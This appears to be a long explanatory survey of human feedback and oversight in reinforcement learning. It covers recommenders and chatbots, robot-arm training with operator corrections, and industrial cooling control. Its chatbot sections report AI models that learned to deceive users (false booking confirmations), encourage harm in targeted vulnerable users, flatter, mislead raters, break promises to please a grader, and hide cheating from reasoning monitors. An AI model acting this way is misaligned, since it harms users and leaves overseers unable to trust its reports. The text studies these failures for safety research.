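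The last column shows the proposed remedy, which adds the second and third measures to the reward. It kept viewers much closer to their original tastes but reduced engagement somewhat. A real company cannot observe tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from 7,500 simulated viewing histories, then used it both to simulate viewers and to evaluate policies. Its estimates ranked the policies correctly, but they were far too high for the policy that most needed flagging. The unpenalised RL policy trained in that simulator had an estimated total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true total was 3.36.

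The experiment shows that an RL recommender can act on the incentive to manipulate users, but it shows little about how often this happens, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which it would. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Their penalty is also debatable because it uses a feed of random items, an odd standard for how tastes develop naturally, and would count against a recommender that led someone to opera. Companies including YouTube and Meta had by then worked on RL recommenders, with what the paper calls significant gains in real-world performance. Like watch time in the video app, these gains do not show whether viewers were better off.

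### Simulated chatbot users

A language model can influence a person in more ways than a list of videos can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. The chatbot learned directly from the ratings, without a separate reward model.

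The team wrote four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings. In one, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the chatbot told them the booking had gone through, or raised doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to support drug use, theft or violence because users who wanted that support rewarded it. It also came to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

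In the fourth setting, the chatbot comes closest to changing the person rating it. A simulated user is considering something harmful, such as smoking, and the conversation continues after she decides. Users who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because real harm often takes longer to appear and many people would not enjoy the experience.

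The chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. At first every user rewarded this, which is unrealistic, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. Short descriptions of each user's character gave the chatbot clues about who these users were. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else ordinary advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

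Targeting makes such behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. After training with that share of vulnerable users, the chatbot scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Its written reasoning was not much help either. When the team had the chatbot reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

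Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations but steered people away from booking, a behaviour the filter was worse at recognising.

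Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar problems, so the result is not limited to one small model. The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real people to give such ratings, which is plausible. That supports a claim about what training can produce, but it is little help in estimating how many users of a commercial chatbot would be affected. The experiments also provide no evidence of long campaigns of persuasion. When the team extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

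### Real users and paid raters

The best-known case with real users came the following spring, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

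According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the new model's automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model because the numbers were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.

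This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake. Several things changed at once, so we cannot tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI also did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the simulated chatbots did. But the episode is direct evidence that a company may have to withdraw a model within days even though users liked it in a trial.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in one respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can use only tricks that work on raters in general. Some tricks do work that broadly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per question to judge answers from models before and after training on human feedback. After training, people judged the answers correct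 more often, although the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. This was an experiment with real raters, not a deployed product.

Mitchell and colleagues cite two later studies that bear on how far to trust users' ratings. One found that people preferred and trusted sycophantic models over less sycophantic ones, although the sycophantic models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did. The other examined real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found some in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. These findings suggest that training on users' ratings would reward such behaviour, but they don't show that it caused the behaviour in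 the models studied.

Mitchell and colleagues see a further risk in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of those steps. A tired person may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success and train on it, the agent will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer will find it even harder to notice a mistake. This feedback loop is a hypothesis that the paper does not test.

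### When training reaches the signal used for checking

In much recent training of language models, a program scores the model's output, for example by running tests on its code. This removes the problem of human raters who are tired or flattered, but the model can still learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary testing cannot show which one the model has learned.

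Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

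| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had only a 9% failure rate when it believed that honesty would benefit it. A developer who tested it only under that belief could have concluded that the model kept its promises.

The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions more strongly favored the grader's supposed preference over that of users or leadership, although the trend varied between tasks. When the documents set users against leadership without involving the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. The team had first checked the method on models deliberately trained to please one known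 party, and the method identified the right one.

When a prompt told the models what the grader likes, they sometimes recognised it as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that.

These were unfinished research versions, and the measurements cover only coding tasks, so they do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released behaved. They also do not show why the tendency grew. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for that question, meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common.

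The other result of 2026 concerns the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, which developers read to look for cheating. When one AI system monitors another, it typically reviews both the actions and this reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

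Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who relied on the reasoning would have thought that cheating was declining. But features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the amount of cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

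In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline. The penalised run was small and unconnected to any production model, and at its end the reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of the cheating. The result shows only that a signal people use for checking can lose some of its value once training acts on it. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

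### What ratings achieved, and how to get better ones

Despite these problems, developers still have good reasons to use human ratings. Before training on human feedback, a language model mostly continued whatever text it received, so it might answer a question with another question. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the trained models also made things up about half as often (21% of cases against 41%), an improvement that flattery alone could not have produced. A developer who gave up human ratings would also need another source for the reward, and a program can't easily judge whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable.

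Giving raters better information would solve some of the problems. The false booking confirmations earned high ratings because users could not see the error message. A rater with access to the tool's log would have rated them lower, and so would a user if the company had asked again on the day of the flight. Better information would not help with the therapy conversations, where the user sees everything the chatbot does and likes it. For those, the developer needs a judge other than the user, preferably one the model has no information about.

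Developers can also choose raters more carefully and check their work. Mitchell and colleagues want the people who approve an agent's output to have the expertise to evaluate it and no stake in its approval. They suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watching whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. They think training on people's preferences can be part of oversight only if someone compares the approvals with an independent measure of review quality.

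Such audits have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers may also change their behavior to score better, for example by leaving a page open longer to look thorough. Developers may similarly be tempted to add the planted errors to the model's training. The model may then learn to avoid those particular errors, and developers will need new ones to test whether anything else has improved.

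## How do people guide a robot while it learns, and what does it cost?

When researchers train a robot on real hardware, they often have a person watch who can take over during an action, because feedback given afterwards, like a rating of a chatbot's answer, may come too late. For example, a robot arm that forces a memory card into its slot at the wrong angle may break the card. This supervision works well for some difficult assembly tasks, but each new task takes hours of an operator's attention.

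### Trial and error on a real arm

An untrained policy moves the robot more or less at random. A real arm can hit the table or damage a part, and somebody or something has to put everything back before the next attempt.

Random movement also rarely succeeds. Many robot projects use a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when it completes the task. This avoids the problems of reward shaping, since nobody has to decide how much reward to give for a half-inserted plug. But a policy that never completes the task receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from.

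A real robot arm can't run faster than real time. Software learning an Atari game may take 100 million steps. A robot that chooses ten actions a second, a common rate in this work, would need 116 days without a break to take that many.

A person can help a robot learn by blocking dangerous actions or by showing it how to succeed. Much of the recent work on robot arms is mainly about the second.

### Teaching software to block what a person would block

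In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a deep RL agent could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as any action that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

In one scheme, the agent proposes an action and a person allows it or substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action. Meanwhile, a second neural network, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions. Once it predicts them well enough on examples it was not trained on, the person leaves and the Blocker takes over permanently.

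The team tested this on three Atari games, each with a made-up catastrophe for the agent to avoid. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Two researchers acted as overseers for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the games slowed down so they could keep up.

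Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not reach the team's goal of zero.

Road Runner was harder partly because an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

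When Saunders and colleagues gave a comparison agent large penalties for catastrophes but did not block them, it never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier as it continues to train. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the team froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. A policy that keeps learning may therefore need a blocker long after it seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

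The team also worked out how much labour the scheme needs:

hours of oversight = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations. The Blocker needed about 120 examples of these attempts, which works out to 4.4 hours of watching. After the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of round-the-clock watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the team estimated at least a year.

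So a safer agent takes longer to oversee, because the Blocker needs examples of the danger. The estimates assume that someone watches every step. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation, which would save time, but the software that triggers the call must never miss a new kind of danger. The researchers also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, whereas a car going too fast on ice may be impossible to stop several seconds before it crashes.

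### How HIL-SERL uses demonstrations and corrections

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robot arms from camera images, with a person serving mainly as a teacher. *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.

The operator first steers the robot arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that can move and turn the arm in any direction, to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. This usually takes around five minutes. A neural network learns to tell the two kinds apart, typically with more than 95% accuracy, and this success classifier then supplies the reward. Next, the operator demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times.

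Training then starts on the real arm. The policy chooses ten actions a second, and the operator can take over with the SpaceMouse at any point. The operator does this often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

The system stores its experience in two buffers. One holds the demonstrations and all the corrections, and the other holds everything that happens during training, including the corrections. Half of each training batch comes from each buffer, so the person's actions get extra weight. For example, if the first buffer held 2,000 steps and the second held 30,000, the system would draw a given step from the first buffer 15 times as often as one from the second.

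The learning algorithm is off-policy, which means it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, such as an operator moving a memory card slightly to the left. The system updates the estimated value of that move much as Q-learning does, except that it estimates the value of what comes next using an action the current policy might choose, not the best one available. The policy then shifts toward actions with higher estimates. It doesn't have to copy the operator, because a correction gets a high value only if it seems to lead to success. If the robot finds a quicker way to insert the card, it can use that instead. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the operator's moves, so the policy can also pick up the operator's hesitations and mistakes.

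Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves, because this makes the value estimates too high, especially early in training. They do not describe the mechanism in detail, but the system's update rule suggests one. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor γ of 0.97, a success 40 steps away is worth about 0.3. If the operator always performs those 40 steps, the network may learn that the situation before the takeover is worth 0.3, even though the policy would fail if left alone. The data from that point on contain only the operator's actions, so the network may give similar values to the policy's worse ones. After a short correction, the policy continues by itself, so the data also include the results of its own actions.

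A conventional controller moves the arm toward the positions set by the policy, adjusting it 1,000 times a second. For most tasks it works like a damped spring between the gripper and its target. The pull grows with distance, which is dangerous if the target is on the other side of a tabletop. The controller therefore caps the distance it responds to, which also caps the force. For example, if the spring pulls with 20 newtons per centimetre and the target is 10 centimetres below the table's surface, the gripper would press on the table with 200 newtons. With a cap of one centimetre, it would press with 20, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The cap works even if the policy sets a bad target while the operator is looking away.

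### What HIL-SERL achieved

| Task | Training (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 100% |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 100% |
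| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Handing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| Average | 2 | 49.7% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues ran 100 trials of each task, so a failure rate of a few per cent could have gone unseen. They also ran ten trials of the whole shelf assembly, chaining the three panel policies. HIL-SERL completed all ten, while imitation completed one. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation.

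For ten of the twelve tasks, the imitation method also learned from corrections, with the same number of training episodes and a similar amount of help. The comparison on those tasks is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning made better use of the operator's time. For the other two, Jenga and pan flipping, the baseline was plain imitation of 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

The paper's summary gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, which leaves out the six hours for the timing belt. All twelve tasks together took nearly 24 hours, with every policy trained from scratch. That is quick for reinforcement learning on real robots, but a factory that often changes its products would have to keep repeating this training.

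The team tested how much the person's help mattered by removing parts of it for three tasks:

| Help from people | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Pan flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except the success classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without corrections, the robot failed completely at the dashboard task, and with them it succeeded, but it learned to flip an object without them. The Jenga robot used no corrections. Each attempt lasts at most two seconds and depends on one flick of a whip, so an operator could hardly improve it halfway through. Luo and colleagues instead gave the robot 30 demonstrations and kept a person in the loop to mark whether each attempt had succeeded.

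The 100% scores also depend on fairly controlled conditions. The memory card's starting position varied within a range of only 4 centimetres, and the team did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried HIL-SERL in larger workspaces, where objects could move by up to 30 centimetres and the arm could rotate freely. After 40 to 65 minutes of training, the robot closed a bin in 93% of attempts, picked up a spoon in 47%, pushed a T-shaped block into place in 27% and hung a decorative knot on a hook in none. These researchers were testing a rival method, and HIL-SERL might have done better with more time. But the results show that learning becomes much harder when the objects and the arm can move more freely.

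### Late and clumsy corrections

Many methods for learning from corrections assume that the operator steps in at the right moment and does the right thing. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They usually stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress or was going backwards, rather than in response to a single bad action. Their corrections were also worse than the demonstrations people gave of the whole task. Sometimes a person may have had another approach in mind, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grip it from the right.

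People are also inconsistent about when they intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

Researchers have found several ways to learn from imperfect help. Zhao and colleagues look at how consistently people act in each situation. When reaching for the knot, people move in much the same way, so the policy has to stay close to what they do. When they try to get it over the hook, their movements vary, and the policy has more freedom to follow its own value estimates:

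distance from the average human action ≤ κ × spread of human actions

Here κ is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. With this method, the robot hung the knot reliably after an hour of training. An imitation method fell to 40% success as the operator added more poor corrections. When a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained a robot to push the T-shaped block, the new method also gave steadier results than imitation. That comparison involved only two people and one task.

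Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for each action the person takes, which encourages the robot to try similar actions. The bonus has less influence as the person steps in less often. Because the mistake that made the person step in is followed by actions that earn the bonus, an ordinary value update would pass some of the bonus back to the mistake and teach the robot to repeat it. The method avoids this by keeping a second set of value estimates without the bonus and using those to predict future reward.

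In three tasks on a real robot arm, all supervised by one person, this approach raised success rates by 10 to 50% over other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. In a separate comparison with four people and simulated robots, HIL-SERL failed to learn within the time allowed.

When a person intervenes, GAINS gives the robot a penalty of 1 for what it did just before. Completing the task earns a reward of 10. People's timing varies, so the same action is penalized only some of the time. GAINS therefore estimates the range of possible returns for each action and chooses the one whose low-end returns are highest. In a simulated box-arranging task, it succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than an earlier method that used a single estimate.

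These methods are easier to reconcile than they look, because a person's correction can be worth trying even if it is imperfect, while the action that prompted it was probably a mistake. *OHP-RL* (2026) instead uses corrections as reference signals that directly shape the policy, rather than as demonstrations to copy.

Better instructions for operators can also help. Zhao and colleagues had operators complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot went badly off course, the operator was to leave it alone until time ran out. The operator was to step in early only after the robot had made the same error twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, the operator gave another full demonstration. The team admits that people could not follow these rules strictly, but it found them a useful guide.

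### Fewer operators, or none

Operators can save labour by helping only when the robot needs it. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), a robot practises in a digital twin, a simulated copy of its workplace, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset gives demonstrations only when it fails. Failed attempts in the twin cannot damage the real robot. The workload was rated at 46.7 on a standard scale of 0 to 100 for partial demonstrations and 60.8 for complete ones, but these ratings come from one operator in a single one-hour session.

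Several robots can also share an operator. *HELP* (2026) describes two people supervising twelve robots. One walks the floor, resets the robots and flags those in trouble, while the other takes control of the flagged robots through a headset. Because the second person works remotely, they don't have to walk between machines and can concentrate on delicate work.

Based on trials with one robot, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would keep an operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show how long a robot might have to wait for help. Even at the upper figure, if the robots needed help independently of one another, two or more would need it at once for about two minutes in every hour. Waiting is usually acceptable for a robot holding a test tube, but not for one about to hit somebody. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*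 (2026), a survey, cites evidence that supervising more robots increases an operator's workload and can reduce awareness of what each robot is doing.

Other researchers want software to make the corrections. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, built AutoSERL, which works from a single demonstration. As the robot practises, AutoSERL compares the robot's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward over time. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres, the system guides it back, but only to a point further along the path. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

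The system stops guiding the robot once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions. Stopping matters because constant guidance can make the policy dependent on it. In a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined when the guidance never stopped.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes to 50 successes in 50 trials) | HIL-SERL (minutes to 50 successes in 50 trials) |
|---|---|---|
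| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL matched or beat HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, and it also produced policies that improved on the demonstration. In the power-plug task, a trained policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

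An operator still marked whether each attempt succeeded. The tasks also suit this approach well because each involves one held object and one target, and nothing changed position between attempts in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned model instead of fixed rules to predict when the robot is about to stall and guide it toward promising positions from past interventions. People deal with the cases the model cannot solve. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the intervention model alongside the policy, so the help can change as the robot improves. It keeps a human override as a separate safety layer, which seems sensible because a model trained to rescue a stalled robot may not recognise a new danger.

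### Correcting robots after deployment

A robot that is already at work can also learn from corrections. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes earlier research in which a person's help both rescued the robot from a failure and improved its policy over time. Teaching the robot this way adds less work, because somebody may have had to rescue it anyway.

Human guidance can also build on what the robot already knows. Teegavarapu and colleagues used corrections to further train vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After this training, two-armed robots put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten trials. Another method that used corrections reached 0% on the bottle task and 30% on the pouring task.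 These were laboratory tasks, and robots that fail this often would still need someone nearby.

Taking over from a working robot can cause problems. *ROVE* cites research on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump, and performance got worse afterwards. A person steering a humanoid must control many joints at once, so *ROVE* assumes that the corrections vary in quality.

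### Are these robots safe to stand next to?

Corrections probably make training safer in some ways. An operator can stop an arm before it hits something, and a robot that learns faster spends less time moving at random. HIL-SERL also trained robots to handle delicate computer parts without ruining them, and the computer started up after the trained policies had assembled its motherboard.

Luo and colleagues measured success, speed and how often the operator stepped in, none of which shows whether the finished policy is safe around people. They also had someone force a gripper open and move objects while the robot was working. The robot recovered and tried again, but this tested only whether it could complete the task. A robot that persists when someone interferes could be a hazard if that person's hand is in the way.

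The reward does little to make the policy careful around people. HIL-SERL rewards the robot for completing the task and discounts later rewards, which favours finishing quickly. If the operator stops the arm just before it hits someone, the robot gets zero reward, as it does for any other unfinished step. If the operator then completes the task, the robot may even learn to value the situation that led to the near miss. The penalties in GAINS and in the Atari scheme address this problem more directly.

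Operators who intervene only when progress stalls may not react to an arm that is moving smoothly toward someone's head. One operator's timing sometimes varied by 3.3 seconds, long enough for an arm travelling at 25 centimetres a second to move more than 80 centimetres. Zhao and colleagues improved a robot's learning by telling operators to leave it alone when it went off course. They could do this because fixed boundaries kept the arm inside its workspace, but those boundaries would not protect a person standing within them.

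A robot can also become safer but less successful. In simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues counted a safety violation whenever the robot left its workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself. When they removed the part of GAINS that strengthens learning from successes, the robot became more cautious, with fewer violations but a success rate about 31% lower. Choosing actions by their worst outcomes improved both measures, so there isn't always a trade-off. But the simulation had no people in it, and the team did not count violations on the real robots.

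Automated helpers have a similar gap. AutoSERL avoids obstacles because the person who gave the demonstration avoided them. If someone later reaches across the path, the system will still guide the robot's arm along it.

Physical limits offer more dependable protection during exploration because they don't rely on the policy or the operator. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for industrial assembly, combines operator takeovers with a control layer that limits contact forces. Its operators can also deliberately cause rare failures so that the robot learns to recover from them. But a force that is harmless to a metal part could injure a finger, and a limit on steady pressure may not prevent a fast arm from hitting someone hard. To find out whether the trained robot is safe near people, researchers would need to measure its speed and contact forces with a test dummy in the workspace and no operator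 ready to step in.

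## How do people keep control of an industrial system that acts by itself?

An operator can watch a robot arm for the hour or two it takes to learn a task, but nobody can watch a cooling plant that closely, because it runs day and night for years. Whittlestone and colleagues see two problems for human oversight of such systems. The software may make too many small decisions for anyone to review, and it may keep learning after installation, possibly faster than people can follow. They wrote in 2021 that existing proposals for AI ethics and governance had not dealt with the second problem.

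They also expected there to be economic pressure to let such systems act without waiting for slow human input. The people who ran the cooling equipment at Google's data centres had already asked for this.

### What it would take to check every decision

A controller that makes one decision every five minutes, a common rate in cooling, makes 288 decisions a day. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes 9.6 hours. A company with twenty such sites would need 192 hours of checking a day, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts. Even two minutes is a short time to check some decisions. One of the controllers described below chooses 12 settings at a time, which would leave ten seconds for each.

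Approving decisions in advance would be even harder. The same controller has about a minute to turn new sensor readings into new settings, so a two-minute review would triple the delay.

The company could instead review only unusual decisions. If 2% fall outside a normal band, one person could check the day's total of about 115 from all twenty sites in under four hours. But nobody would look at the other 5,645, and some errors stay inside the band. For example, a faulty sensor might lead the software to cool the water one degree more than necessary every day without ever choosing an unusual setting.

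Checking a random 1% of the remaining decisions would add just under two hours. A reviewer who can recognise a mistake would have a 94% chance of seeing one that affects 5% of decisions, but only about a 5% chance if it affects 0.1%. For rare errors, people need a control that doesn't depend on reading each decision.

### From advice to direct control at Google

In the most cautious arrangement, the software only gives advice, and nothing in the plant changes until an operator carries it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google began this way in 2016. Its operators checked the software's recommendations for cooling the data centres and made the changes themselves.

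The operators learned some useful practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they said its recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. A local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. The operators could return to the conventional controls at any time.

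The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google had kept the software within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Both figures are relative to the data centres' past performance, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), an earlier claim that the advisory system had cut cooling energy by 40% drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

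There is also some doubt about whether the data-centre controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because it may have used predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. But the Google and DeepMind researchers who later worked on commercial buildings describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The distinction matters little for oversight, because either way a learned model acts every five minutes and changes as new data arrive.

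### Limits on settings and limits on results

The later work is better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems. The software in the trial, BCOOLER, ran the machines that chill water for a university campus and for a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

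Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of its 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. All of them obey 59 rules about which settings it may choose. Ten neural networks then predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes to energy use and to 24 sensor readings that have limits of their own. BCOOLER keeps a combination only if, for every reading with an upper limit,

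average of the ten predictions + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

For example, suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and the networks predict an average of 44°F for a combination. The combination passes if their predictions have a spread of half a degree, but BCOOLER discards it if the spread is a degree and a half. Of the combinations that pass, BCOOLER usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for how much the networks disagree. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explores by choosing a promising combination whose effects are less certain, but still only from those that passed.

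These two sets of limits give different degrees of protection. If a chiller's target temperature is limited to between 40°F and 52°F, the software can never send a number outside that range. But the temperature the water actually reaches also depends on the weather and on what people in the building do, so Luo, Paduraru and colleagues could not guarantee limits on results like this one. BCOOLER kept within those limits most of the time, about as reliably as the conventional program.

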